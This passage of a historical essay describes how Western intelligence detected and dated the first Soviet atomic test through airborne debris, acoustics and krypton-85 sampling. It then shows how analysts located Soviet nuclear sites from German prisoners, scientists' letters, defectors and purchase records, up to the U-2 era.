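On 3 September 1949 a B-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, registered 85 counts per minute, and a second registered 153. As Gordin writes, the first paper caused an alert only because the threshold had been lowered a month earlier, but the second would have caused one even under the old threshold.

This time the technicians in Alaska measured the first paper every half hour or so, instead of just once, and sent the results to AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington, where the staff plotted them. Natural radioactivity would have faded quickly, but the curve increasingly looked like that of fresh fission products. The staff found this hard to believe. A chart left in the room after Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

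The plane might have crossed the front or the back edge of a radioactive cloud, and AFOAT-1 needed to know which way to send the next plane. It ordered a flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday. On Monday evening it learned that a filter paper exposed over the North Pacific had registered about 1,000 counts per minute, twenty times the threshold. Between 3 and 16 September American crews flew 92 special flights, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute.

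Tracerlab had opened a laboratory in Berkeley, California, for this work. At 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday 7 September, its chemists telephoned Washington to report radioactive barium and cerium. Before 9 a.m. they had also found molybdenum. A volcano may release natural radioactivity, but it does not produce short-lived isotopes of these elements in any quantity.

The CIA was more cautious. In a memorandum of 9 September, which the website Atomic Archive reproduces as *Report of Surveillance* (1949), Hillenkoetter listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, volcanic activity, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. He gave some weight to volcanic activity because a volcano had erupted in northern Japan on 2 September, but Tracerlab's results had made that explanation unlikely two days before the memorandum. A release from a plutonium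 plant was a more reasonable alternative, because reactors make the same fission products as bombs. According to Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, American intelligence took another 12 days to confirm to Truman that the cause was a bomb.

By this time the cloud had crossed North America and was over the Atlantic. With Truman's permission, the Americans told the British on 10 September that it was about to pass north of Scotland. They expected each cubic foot of air to produce about one radioactive decay every four minutes, too few to distinguish from the background, but a filter could collect particles from tens of thousands of cubic feet. British crews flew special missions and collected samples up to about 20 times as radioactive as any they had obtained from Sandstone. Burr points out that their next routine flight was not due until 14 September,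 so without the warning they could have missed important evidence.

The US Navy had found debris without aircraft by testing rainwater, since rain washes dust out of the air. Its scientists copied a method from Washington's waterworks, adding aluminium sulphate to the water to form a fluffy solid that trapped the fine particles and sank. In 1948 they treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands and identified debris from Sandstone in the resulting five gallons of sludge. A permanent system needed clean collecting surfaces. Scrubbing the laboratory's own roof did not remove all the fallout from earlier American tests, and the next rain washed more of it out. The Navy therefore bought aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet and set them up in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska.

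In *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall asking for $80,000 for their network when the Air Force wanted $32 million. Critics objected that the method needed rain to fall on a station while the radioactive cloud was overhead. In September 1949 it rained at both stations, and the Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute for the main fission products. The chemists later separated a tiny amount of plutonium from these samples.

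Meanwhile, the Research and Development Board's summer panel delivered a report recommending less research and a budget $1.7 million below what the Air Force had already committed. The board quickly approved the proposal, and by 16 September AFOAT-1 had received an order cancelling further spending. William Webster, the Defense Department's deputy for atomic energy, had known about the debris for over a week and persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

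Vandenberg, now chief of staff of the Air Force, asked a small group to review the evidence. Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, led the group, and Oppenheimer was a member. They heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British, and agreed on 20 September that the debris was consistent with a bomb similar to the first American one. On 23 September officials met in the White House to discuss when to make the finding public. Some wanted to wait a few days for more chemical analysis. Then the president's press secretary learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was already on the news wires, and Truman's statement went out at once.

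### Dating an explosion from its debris

The laboratories could tell when the explosion had happened because each fission product decays at a fixed rate. A bomb creates its fission products in known proportions within a fraction of a second. The faster-decaying ones then become scarcer relative to the slower ones, so the ratio between any two shows how much time has passed.

Let R₀ be the ratio of fast-decaying to slow-decaying atoms at the moment of the explosion, and R the ratio in the laboratory. If the half-lives are T₁ for the faster product and T₂ for the slower one, the age t of the debris is:

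t = log₂(R₀ / R) ÷ (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

Tracerlab found both molybdenum-99, with a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140, with a half-life of 12.75 days. A plutonium bomb makes roughly equal numbers of atoms of the two, so their initial ratio, R₀, is about 1. As an invented example, suppose that early on 7 September a chemist had found 17 atoms of molybdenum-99 for every 100 of barium-140. The base-2 logarithm of 1/0.17 is 2.56, and the difference between 1/2.75 and 1/12.75 is 0.285 per day. Dividing 2.56 by 0.285 gives 9.0 days, which puts the explosion early on 29 August.

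The accuracy of the date depends on the choice of isotopes. A 10 percent error in R₀ would shift the date in this example by about half a day. With cerium-141 and cerium-144, which have half-lives of about 33 and 285 days, the same error would shift it by five days. Short-lived products therefore give much better dates, but only if aircraft collect the debris soon after the explosion.

The same method helped to rule out an accident at a plutonium plant. Reactor fuel builds up fission products over weeks or months, so different pairs of isotopes give different ages, whereas every pair from bomb debris gives the same age. Tracerlab's staff called these dates "radioactive birthdays" and looked for a sample in which they all agreed.

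Accounts of the result differ. Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, an hour before it took place. AFOAT-1's own report gave a range of 27 to 30 August, and Vandenberg told the Secretary of Defense that it was between 26 and 29 August. Gordin writes that the Americans settled on 27 August as the probable date and believed it until the mid-1950s. If Tracerlab did get within an hour, it was partly lucky, since a small error in the starting ratios would have shifted its estimate by several hours. A range of dates better reflected the precision of the chemistry. Los Alamos, which analysed a sample independently, reported on 4 October only that the debris was probably a month old or less.

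### What the debris showed about the bomb

AFOAT-1 also concluded from the fission products that the Soviets had used plutonium. Plutonium fission produces many times more of certain isotopes than uranium-235 fission does, including silver-111, which the chemists identified.

The samples also contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. This suggested that the plutonium core had a shell of ordinary uranium around it, called a tamper, which holds the core together slightly longer so that more of it can react. Tracerlab needed a comparison sample to interpret the neptunium, but nobody had prepared one yet. Los Alamos irradiated one over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday.

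The Nagasaki bomb had also used plutonium with a uranium tamper. The plutonium meant that the Soviets had been running a reactor and a chemical separation plant for some time, which the CIA's forecasts had not allowed for. The US government kept the finding top secret for more than a dozen years. It nearly got out within weeks, when Sumner Pike, an atomic energy commissioner, casually mentioned the plutonium in a speech at a hotel banquet with reporters present. Friedman and his colleagues, who were in the audience, were horrified, but nobody else seems to have noticed.

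In August 1953 Soviet leaders hinted that they had a hydrogen bomb, and the Americans recorded an explosion a few days later. Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and others used the debris to reconstruct a device with alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, set off by ordinary explosives. They recognised it as a design that American physicists had already considered and thought was a dead end. The first full American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, had produced such intense radiation that its debris contained previously unknown elements, but the Soviet debris had none of them. American leaders therefore learned that the Soviets did not yet have the more powerful type of weapon. Soviet physicists tested one in November 1955.

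### What the debris could not show

Finding the test site was much harder, because meteorologists had to know the winds over the Soviet Union for the first few days after the explosion to trace the cloud back to its source, and the Soviets did not publish them. The analysts instead used the geostrophic wind, which is the wind that would blow if differences in air pressure exactly balanced the effect of the Earth's rotation. Gordin gives its error as up to 25 percent in either direction, so for a cloud that had travelled 5,000 kilometres, the estimated starting point could be off by more than 1,000 kilometres.

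At Sandstone the same approach had located the explosions with what the Air Force called surprising accuracy, but the meteorologists had good wind measurements and already knew where the explosions had taken place. For the Soviet test, the Bush panel could say only that the source lay between 35 and 170 degrees east. At the latitude of Semipalatinsk, that range spans over 9,000 kilometres and covers nearly the whole Soviet Union, from Moscow to Kamchatka.

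Analysts also could not tell from the dust which reactor had made the plutonium or which city had assembled the bomb. They could not even be sure that this was the first Soviet test. Radioactive material could sometimes help identify a plant, as uranium traces on a fur hat later did, but someone had to bring the material out from near the site.

The best information on the location came from sound. During the alert nobody had found anything useful in the records of the Army's low-frequency listening stations, but Northrup and Rock write that a close re-examination later revealed weak signals at two of them. If a station has several detectors, analysts can work out the direction a sound came from, because the wave reaches each detector at a slightly different moment. The directions from two stations cross at the source, and once analysts know the distance they can calculate when the explosion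 happened. The explosion was far beyond the range at which such equipment had worked at Sandstone, and Oppenheimer's committee had refused to fund the research that might have improved it.

According to Northrup and Rock, the signals placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk at 0100 Greenwich time on 28 August, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. The hour is right, but the date is a day early, since the bomb exploded at 7 a.m. local time on 29 August, or 0100 Greenwich time the same day. The mistake was probably made in writing the article and not in the acoustic analysis, which Burr reports was accurate to within about 10 minutes and 100 miles. An error of exactly 24 hours would be very odd in such a calculation, and Northrup had put 29 August in the title of an earlier version of the history. The yield estimate is close to the figure of about 22 kilotons in Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic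 Bomb*.

The location was probably less certain than Northrup and Rock make it sound. Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, writes that AFOAT-1 used the acoustic records to place the test in the Soviet Union but ranked Semipalatinsk as one of the less likely areas. After September 1949 the Air Force had no more trouble getting money, and its acoustic network improved, but it still placed the second Soviet test, in September 1951, roughly 300 kilometres from the real site. In 1957, after more than twenty tests near Semipalatinsk, Lowenhaupt still did not know the location of any of them to within thirty miles.

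Before the end of 1949, Kim Philby, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, told the Soviets how the Americans had detected their first test. The information did not help them much, since the Americans continued to collect debris from later Soviet tests in the open air.

### Krypton-85 and the plutonium total

A bomb test showed that the Soviets had some plutonium. To find out how much they were making, AFOAT-1 measured krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel alongside the plutonium and escapes when a chemical plant dissolves the fuel. The gas reacts with almost nothing, does not wash out in the rain, and has a half-life of nearly 11 years, so it builds up in the atmosphere and its level reflects how much fuel plants have processed over time. Unlike a passing cloud of bomb debris, krypton from a plutonium plant could still be sampled a year later.

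Estimating Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85 is simple in principle. Analysts measure the gas's concentration in the air, calculate the total in the atmosphere, add back what has decayed, and subtract what other countries have released. They then divide the remainder by the amount of krypton-85 released per gram of plutonium.

The quantities of krypton-85 are extremely small. Based on standard fission data, a year's fuel from a 100-megawatt reactor, like the first one at Ozersk, would contain enough of the gas to produce about 580 trillion disintegrations per second. If it spread evenly through the atmosphere, a cubic metre of air would have about one disintegration every two hours. Technicians therefore had to extract krypton from large volumes of air before they could measure any change.

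The method also required knowing how the gas was distributed, and a Defense Department panel complained in July 1951 that nobody did. The panel still gave the method high priority and hoped to use it to locate Soviet plants as well. It was harder to allow for plutonium made outside the Soviet Union, a need that two AFOAT-1 officials, one of them Northrup, had written about in March 1951. The United States knew its own output and could ask the British and Canadians for theirs, but French output was more difficult to account for once France had its own program.

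Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of krypton-85, give or take 10, and friendly countries have released 80. The Soviet share is then 20, give or take 10, so a 10 percent error in the measurement could produce a 50 percent error in the estimate of Soviet plutonium. The percentage error grew as the West made more plutonium.

Krypton-85 also revealed nothing about enriched uranium, because enrichment does not split atoms. When Burr published these documents, the CIA was still withholding its estimates of the Soviet stockpile, so outsiders could not judge how accurate the krypton figures were. The government evidently valued them. In May 1960, within weeks of losing a U-2 over the Urals, it was resuming U-2 flights elsewhere to sample the air for gases from plutonium production, using weather research as cover. By 1962 the Air Force had a krypton collector the size of a refrigerator, small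 enough to run inside an embassy without the host country's approval.

### After the test ban

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Soviet tests moved underground, where the rock held in nearly all the debris unless an explosion leaked, so the Americans lost their best source of information on the design of Soviet bombs. Seismic stations could still record the time, place and approximate size of a large underground explosion, but they could not show whether the core was plutonium or uranium, or how it was arranged. Invention & Technology suggests that Moscow did not mind signing because it had already lost too many secrets through airborne debris.

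The Air Force still expanded its sampling network. President Kennedy's administration had promised the Senate that it would police the ban, which required proof that nobody was testing in the open. From 1964 a project called Clear Sky put more filter units at American embassies. Neither China nor France had joined the treaty. In its official history for the second half of 1964, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (formerly AFOAT-1) ranked the detection of the first Chinese test in October as the most important event of the period.

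The plutonium plants kept releasing krypton-85 after the tests moved underground, because they still had to dissolve their fuel. In September 1965 the State Department wrote to its embassy in Buenos Aires about sampling flights from an Argentine air base, again under a weather cover. The flights were meant to measure how much plutonium the Soviet Union and China were making.

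## Letters, defectors and returning Germans, 1946 to 1958

Unlike debris from the first Soviet test, people who had worked near the plants that made the bomb could sometimes help analysts locate them. Germans were the easiest of these people for Western intelligence to reach. After the war, the Soviet Union had put German prisoners to work in its factories and on secret building sites, and had taken thousands of German scientists and technicians to help with weapons research. American and British intelligence read the scientists' mail while they were in the Soviet Union and questioned very large numbers of returning Germans. Most of the survivors were home by 1958.

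### The prisoners

Through Project Wringer, the US Air Force interviewed over 300,000 former prisoners in the American zone of Germany between 1947 and 1956, according to *The WRINGER Collection*, a guide to the surviving reports, which fill 1,350 boxes. A similar program in Japan questioned Japanese prisoners. The British ran their own interviews at the Friedland reception camp, where Maddrell estimates they saw about a quarter of a million men from 1948 to 1951, in *Die West-Geheimdienste und die Flüchtlinge aus Ostdeutschland*, a chapter on Western intelligence and East German refugees.

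Anyone who seemed to know something useful at the first interview went on to a longer one. The British and Americans later used the same system for refugees from East Germany. An East German secret police file describes an engineer whom British officers questioned eight or nine times about the one factory where he had worked.

Most prisoners had been labourers and knew no secrets, but nearly all could roughly describe the places where they had worked. Interviewers asked about airfields, aircraft factories, shipyards, uranium mines and research institutes, and the US Air Force used the answers to plan nuclear attacks. Elkes (2008), reviewing Maddrell's book *Spying on Science*, reports that prisoners gave the locations of some 100 chemical factories and 80 other installations. One was at Shikhany on the Volga, the main Soviet range for testing chemical weapons. The Soviet Union did not admit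 to having such weapons until 1987.

The nuclear program also used prisoners as builders. Some who reached West Germany from 1948 onward had helped build two institutes for German scientists near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Miners who fled the Soviet-run uranium mines in Saxony helped analysts estimate how much ore the Soviets were getting, which earlier estimates had badly understated.

In the autumn of 1949 Major-General Haydon, the head of British intelligence in the occupation, called the prisoners one of the most productive and steady sources on Russia available in Germany. But most individuals could contribute little. According to a 1956 foreign ministry estimate, only 6 percent of East German refugees had anything useful to report. Most of the prisoners also knew only fragments, and the method worked because the services could put many of these together.

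### The scientists' mail

The scientists knew much more than the prisoners but did not return home for years. By the end of 1945, American and British intelligence had learned that the Soviets had recruited well over a hundred German technicians for nuclear work and grouped them around a few prominent scientists. The table lists the seven groups that analysts eventually identified and what each worked on.

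| Leader | Main work | Location in the early 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaus Riehl | Uranium metal | Elektrostal, near Moscow |
| Gustav Hertz | Uranium enrichment, including the theory of gaseous diffusion | Agudzeri, near Sukhumi |
| Manfred von Ardenne | Electromagnetic enrichment | Sinop, near Sukhumi |
| Peter Adolf Thiessen | Barriers for gaseous diffusion | Sinop, near Sukhumi |
| Max Volmer | Heavy water | Moscow |
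| Hans Born | Biological effects of radiation | Sungul, near Kyshtym |
| Heinz Pose | Reactor design | Obninsk, southwest of Moscow |

Agents in East Germany reported early that several of the groups had gone to the Black Sea. The scientists' letters home proved much more useful than agents, though Lowenhaupt admits that the services found them by chance. In March 1946 a letter from Hertz to his son gave the name and Berlin address of the Soviet officer who handled the mail. That October Riehl wrote from Elektrostal and named the town.

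The Soviets soon became more careful. In early 1947 four German scientists who had been to the Soviet Union for job interviews fled to the West, and afterwards no East German learned anything official about the scientists' work. Censors went through every letter, and all the letters now carried the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Moscow.

The British and Americans decided to prepare for the scientists' return by working out from the mail who belonged to each group and what each person was likely to know. They could then choose whom to approach and what to ask. In 1951 they extended the work to German scientists in every field, under the name Operation Dragon. The US Army Security Agency intercepted most of the letters, and British analysts compared them.

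Since every letter had the same address, the analysts used family news to work out who lived near whom. Seven writers mentioned the death of a small child who had been playing with matches, so all seven probably lived in the same settlement. Two of them also mentioned an outbreak of scarlet fever, as did a Frau Schrottke, so the analysts placed her there too. According to another letter, the Schrottkes and a family called Bernhardt had visited each other on successive days. The analysts pieced together the membership of von Ardenne's group from such gossip, which the censors had evidently thought harmless.

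### Finding the Born group

Born's specialists in the effects of radiation left Elektrostal in 1948, and the analysts lost track of them. Their location mattered because such a group would probably be near a reactor. In 1951 British scientific intelligence found the group by using two kinds of information that the censors had left in the letters.

The group wrote a great deal about the weather and also described hills. For each day that a letter described, analysts used the Soviet weather chart to mark the hilly areas where conditions matched. They laid about a dozen of these overlays on top of one another. Only one area appeared on all of them, a stretch of the Urals reaching 100 to 200 miles north and south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). The northern part matched slightly better.

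The method needed many letters and even then could not pick out a town. If each overlay had ruled out half the country independently of the others, twelve overlays would have left one part in 4,096, or about 5,500 square kilometres. The real overlays left a larger area because neighbouring places usually have the same weather, so a second rainy day often ruled out few places that the first had not.

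To narrow the area, analysts used a letter from Rintelen, who had travelled from Sukhumi to join the group. He had spent 10 December in a city where he rode the underground, and Moscow was then the only Soviet city that had one. He left that evening and on 12 December reached what he called the next large town from his destination. The following evening he took another train for five hours, and on 14 December he arrived after a two-hour bus ride.

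The analysts compared this account with the railway timetables. The large town had to be Perm or Sverdlovsk, since Chelyabinsk lay outside the weather area. They then looked for a journey that would have forced Rintelen to wait until the next day.

| Possible journey | What the timetable showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perm to Kizel | A five-hour train left at 16:20 on 12 December | No need to wait a day |
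| Perm to Nizhny Tagil | A train left at 11:50 and arrived near midnight on 12 December | No need to wait a day |
| Sverdlovsk, trains after 18:00 | Five trains left after Rintelen would have arrived | No need to wait a day |
| Sverdlovsk to Kamyshlov | Five-hour trains left at 13:00 and 15:25 | Probably a day's wait, but Kamyshlov is east of the hills |
| Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym | A five-hour train left at 14:20 | A day's wait, in hilly country |

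The trains from Moscow reached Sverdlovsk at 15:20, 16:09 and 17:02, so Rintelen would have missed the 14:20 to Kyshtym and had to stay overnight. He had described an evening journey, which fit poorly with a 14:20 departure, but the analysts reasoned that most of the ride, which ended at 19:20, would be in the dark so far north in mid-December. They concluded that the group was a two-hour bus ride, or some 20 to 30 miles, from Kyshtym.

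They were right. Prisoners who returned in 1954 confirmed that the group had been at Sungul. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) places Sungul 20 miles northeast of the plutonium works at Ozersk. Using the weather alone, the analysts would have looked slightly towards the wrong end of the Urals, and the timetable would have been of little use without a limited area to search.

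### Obninsk and the eclipse

Analysts found Pose's reactor group in a similar way. Krebs, one of the scientists who had fled in 1947, had heard that it was somewhere east of the Urals. But the letters described a place three hours from Moscow by bus and two and a half by train, with good swimming in a river and new suburbs being built. American analysts suggested it was near Maloyaroslavets, southwest of Moscow.

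The British had many more letters and found three further clues in them: a market town was half an hour away by bus, the nearest big hospital was 15 kilometres away, and the trains back from Moscow "did not fit well". Obnino station matched all of this. It was near the point where the railway crossed the Protva River, two and a half hours from Moscow and 15 kilometres from Maloyaroslavets. The only morning train to Moscow left at 07:50 and the last suitable train back left at 16:30, so a visitor spent almost as long on trains as in the city. About ten other places were the right distance from Moscow, but most had no river good for swimming, and the rest were large towns or had convenient evening trains.

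In August 1953 a Western attaché took photographs from the railway bridge. They showed large buildings under construction and a tall chimney with a blower house, of the kind a reactor usually needs. Photo interpreters compared the pictures with German aerial photographs from the war and calculated that the chimney was almost 210 feet high. The next year the Soviet government announced that the world's first nuclear power station was operating at Obninsk, the town served by Obnino station.

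Judging by the postmarks, most of the scientists had by then moved to Sukhumi for their cooling-off period. Analysts wanted better proof of their location, since the Soviets could have posted the letters from anywhere. Miss Verena Weber supplied it in a letter to her aunt about the eclipse of 30 June 1954. She wrote that it lasted from half past four to half past six and covered 97 percent of the sun.

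How much of the sun an eclipse covers depends on the observer's distance from the path of the moon's shadow, and the time depends on the observer's position along that path. Together the two figures give a rough location. The US Naval Observatory calculated that the eclipse near Sukhumi would last from about 16:23 to 18:35 and cover slightly more than 97 percent of the sun at its peak. The letters' descriptions of the climate and plants also fitted the Black Sea coast.

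### Two defectors and the nickel mesh

Letters revealed less about the work of Soviet scientists, who did not write to relatives in Germany. The services needed Soviet defectors to learn about that work, and they got two valuable ones. The first, a scientist code-named "Gong", defected in 1949. In 1947 he had worked at a Moscow chemistry institute on porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion, a problem for which the authorities had offered a prize of 100,000 rubles. He had also visited a secret laboratory in west Moscow and talked to its deputy director, Isaac Kikoin.

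Analysts already knew of a Colonel "K. K." Kikoin who had recruited Hertz in Germany in 1945. Gong's account suggested that he was in charge of Soviet research on gaseous diffusion. Analysts could also check Gong's description of the membranes against published work. Gong's former boss, Dmitriy Petrov, had written papers on "skeleton catalysts" in 1947 and 1948. Petrov made them by the method Gong had described, and their pores were about the right size for separating uranium.

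Gong made at least one mistake. He thought he had visited Special Laboratory No. 3, but in 1952 the British traced that laboratory to the south of Moscow by comparing the accounts of several former prisoners with that of a man who had delivered a particle accelerator there from Dresden. The CIA's Biographic Register then identified the laboratory in west Moscow by rearranging the 1951 Moscow telephone book, once by number and once by street address. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave an address for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences". The rearranged book showed three telephone numbers at that address and several hundred people listed under them, including Kikoin and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program. Together, the entries formed a partial staff list of the laboratory that led Soviet reactor and diffusion research.

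The second defector, "Icarus", was a colonel in the security police who had handled supplies for the nuclear program, first in Moscow and then at the Saxon uranium mines. He defected in 1950 and gave the Americans the names of the people who ran the program's purchasing. One was Panin, who headed a warehouse with the address Post Box 200, Moscow. Icarus also correctly named two officers in Berlin whose names analysts had seen only in garbled form in the scientists' letters.

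CIA officers used these names to investigate the program's Berlin office. One of its sections handled the German scientists' letters and parcels, and the other bought special equipment. In 1952 and 1953 the officers learned that the office was arranging to buy several million square feet of very fine nickel wire mesh a year. At least one consignment went by air to Post Box 200.

The address showed that the mesh was for the nuclear program, and its specifications and quantity meant that the only plausible use there was to support diffusion barriers. A barrier needs holes small enough to separate the molecules, but it also has to be strong, and mesh can support a thin porous layer. In 1954 a returning prisoner named Von Maydell confirmed this use. He reported that Thiessen's group had developed a barrier of nickel powder, heated until the grains stuck together and backed with nickel mesh, and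 that Soviet diffusion plants had used it since 1950.

Analysts also traced Soviet purchases to the United States. An officer named Sidenko, who had handled the German scientists' mail in Berlin, worked from December 1946 to June 1948 at Amtorg, the Soviet trade mission in New York. The analysts identified about three million dollars' worth of goods that his group had apparently bought for the nuclear program, including a complete plant for extracting radium from uranium waste. One of Sidenko's colleagues had tried to buy leak detectors of a type used in American enrichment plants, and another had wanted fine wire mesh "for electronic equipment". Lowenhaupt and his colleagues also studied Amtorg's order numbers, hoping to understand similar numbers on goods from Germany, but the Soviets had tightened the system by the time they worked it out.

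The mesh showed what kind of enrichment the Soviets were pursuing, but not where the plant was or how much it made. A National Intelligence Estimate of February 1954, quoted by Bukharin, found "only meager evidence" on Soviet enrichment and described this as one of the most serious gaps in knowledge of the program.

### The return of 1955

East German officials also wanted the scientists. A report from December 1954, which Maddrell translated for the Cold War International History Project, lists 139 families (405 people) who were waiting to leave the Soviet Union. The Soviets had named 18 scientists who should stay in East Germany because they had done important research. The report suggested keeping Riehl, the most valued of them, by showing him respect and giving him suitable work, and keeping von Ardenne by exploiting his greed and his need for admiration.

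The plan for von Ardenne worked well. Walter Ulbricht, the leader of the ruling party, gave him a private institute in Dresden and a chauffeured limousine. Volmer stayed too, on a salary of 15,000 marks, and became president of the East German Academy of Sciences. Hertz, Pose and Max Steenbeck, who had led centrifuge research at Sukhumi, also did not respond to Western approaches.

Riehl arrived in East Germany on 4 April 1955 and was in British hands by the beginning of June. In July the ruling party, apparently unaware that he had left or hoping to get him back, awarded him a salary of 12,000 marks. According to Lowenhaupt, he left as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. This was probably only part of the reason, since the December report had already noted information that he intended to leave. At least four others among the 18 fled, as did many junior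 members of the groups. The British recruited and questioned returning scientists in an operation they called Dragon Return.

The interrogators already knew from the letters who had worked with whom. Lowenhaupt was astonished by how much technical detail they obtained. Riehl and his colleagues described the uranium processes at Elektrostal. Others had helped set up a barrier factory there and knew how much nickel mesh the workers wasted in cutting and manufacture. With those figures, analysts could convert purchases of mesh into an area of finished barrier.

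The German scientists' mathematical theory of gaseous diffusion looked familiar to the Americans. Someone compared it with papers that Klaus Fuchs had written during the war and recognised the symbols and formulas. The Soviets had evidently passed Fuchs's work to the Germans.

Members of Born's group did not know about the reactor near Sungul, but they gave analysts a way to connect it to Sungul. They separated useful isotopes from radioactive waste that they called "soup". According to Burr, it came in one-litre steel canisters that sometimes leaked. The scientists told their interrogators that the soup came from a place called Teche. American files named Teche among the villages east of Kyshtym that had disappeared from the Soviet government's published list of administrative centres in 1950. It lay inside the area that former prisoners had already described as the reactor site.

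The returning scientists also revealed where the enrichment plant was. Several prisoners had known that Germans from Sukhumi visited it, but they knew it only as "Kefirstadt", or Kefir City, after the fermented milk that was the favourite drink there. Analysts had thought the most likely site was Nizhnaya Tura, in the Urals, because the Soviets had built a large power station there after the war. In 1955 the scientists identified Kefirstadt as Verkh-Neivinsk, the closed city now called Novouralsk.

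This left the analysts unable to explain Nizhnaya Tura. They supposed that its power station sent electricity south to Verkh-Neivinsk, because the Soviet technical press had mentioned a transmission line running that way. Bukharin's list of the closed cities shows that both places were in fact enriching uranium at the time.

### How much the Germans could know

The scientists still talked after the cooling-off period, but by then most of their knowledge was nearly three years old. Lowenhaupt wrote in 1967 that the Soviets had never put into practice any of the enrichment methods studied at Sukhumi except the gaseous diffusion barrier. He counted the centrifuge among the unused methods, but the Soviets had by then been running centrifuges on an industrial scale for several years.

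The Soviets had also kept the Germans away from weapons design and, increasingly, from important reactor work. At Obninsk, Pose's group helped with research on cooling reactors with liquid metal but never learned the results. At an international conference in 1955, Soviet scientists described similar research without naming the institute. Their methods and conditions matched the Germans' descriptions closely enough for the CIA to connect the research to the work at Obninsk.

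Much of what other witnesses reported was rumour. One source who had been inside the underground plutonium plant near Krasnoyarsk in 1957 could report only that some people there were convinced it was an atomic installation. Even eyewitnesses could get details wrong. A man working at a soda plant in Kazakhstan described a fireball, a shaking building and air "crackling with pressure", and dated the explosion to 8 December 1955. A State Department official noted that the United States knew of no test that day. Burr thinks the man saw the hydrogen bomb test of 22 November. Another witness described a small nuclear explosion in mid-May 1956, when no test is known to have taken place.

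Analysts could catch errors like these because they had independent evidence. They had dates from the network that detected Soviet tests, and attachés could sometimes photograph a site from a train. In 1955 and 1956 they could also compare the scientists' statements with conversations on Soviet military cables, which the CIA and MI6 were tapping from a tunnel under Berlin. But some of the best-informed scientists refused to talk, which left analysts with no statements to check. Heinz Barwich, who had helped get the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neivinsk working, dined with American nuclear experts in Amsterdam in 1957. When they asked about diffusion, he became so uncomfortable that they had to change the subject. He defected in 1964, when most of his knowledge of the plant was over nine years old.

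Lowenhaupt nevertheless wrote that without the Germans' evidence, the CIA could not have understood the later U-2 photographs of Soviet enrichment and uranium metal plants. He had been one of the analysts and was writing for colleagues in a secret CIA journal, so he had some reason to think well of the work. But he also knew better than most how the photographs had looked to people trying to interpret them.

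Maddrell broadly agrees with him. In his doctoral thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, he calls the Germans "the missing link between Ultra and the U-2", Ultra being the wartime decoding of German messages. He later explained that U-2 pilots followed routes based on German reports and that the scientists' accounts helped interpreters understand the pictures. Human sources had also guided an earlier flight over a missile site. In 1953 a British Canberra flew over the rocket range at Kapustin Yar, after a Soviet defector had given its approximate location and returning Germans its exact position. O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the shadow*, also finds that the returnees gave the West its first insights into Soviet military research centres and a basis for collecting more intelligence.

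Prisoners did more than the scientists to locate the sites. Maddrell notes that the scientists mostly confirmed locations that prisoners had supplied several years earlier, and that much of their other information was out of date or of little value. Kefirstadt was an important exception. The scientists contributed mainly by explaining what happened inside the buildings, which photographs could not show and most prisoners had never seen.

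In *Spying on Science*, Maddrell treats interrogation and spying in Germany as the most important source on Soviet weapons research until 1956, when the U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union, and as a key source until 1961. Bukharin credits the Germans with much of the West's initial information but judges that long-range technical systems, such as cameras and air sampling, were the best sources over the Cold War as a whole. The two views are compatible if the Germans mattered most in the early years.

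Lowenhaupt's claim is most convincing for identifying an enrichment plant and the process inside it, and much weaker for measuring the plant's output. The Germans had described the barrier in detail, but they had not seen the plants in full operation after 1952. Von Maydell's account also suggested that Soviet plants ran under very different conditions from American ones. In 1965, American intelligence had reasonably good figures for the diffusion plants' electricity consumption but was still very unsure how efficiently the plants used that electricity.

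## Balloons and the U-2, 1956 to 1960

By 1956 returning Germans had told the CIA a lot about the Soviet nuclear plants, but the agency had hardly any photographs of them. Drifting balloons and then the U-2 spy plane began to supply some. Because the U-2's best photographs covered only a narrow strip, analysts still relied on witnesses' reports to know where to send the plane.

Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs since the first Soviet test, and in 1949 he argued for photographing the nuclear sites in the Urals. He knew that wartime analysts had estimated the output of the Jáchymov uranium mines quite accurately from pictures taken a year apart. By his own account, he persuaded an Air Force colleague to submit a plan for a B-25 bomber to take off from Iran, fly north over the Urals and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused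 permission on 30 December 1949.

American military aircraft photographed the edges of the Soviet Union, entering through gaps in the radar coverage. One flew 450 miles inland to the Siberian town of Igarka. But from 1950 Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that came near the border, and few crews went deep. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020) reports that neither these flights nor the British ones photographed a missile installation, which casts doubt on Maddrell's account of a Canberra over the Kapustin Yar rocket range in 1953. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, treats that flight as a myth in comments published in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson 2013).

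### The Genetrix balloons

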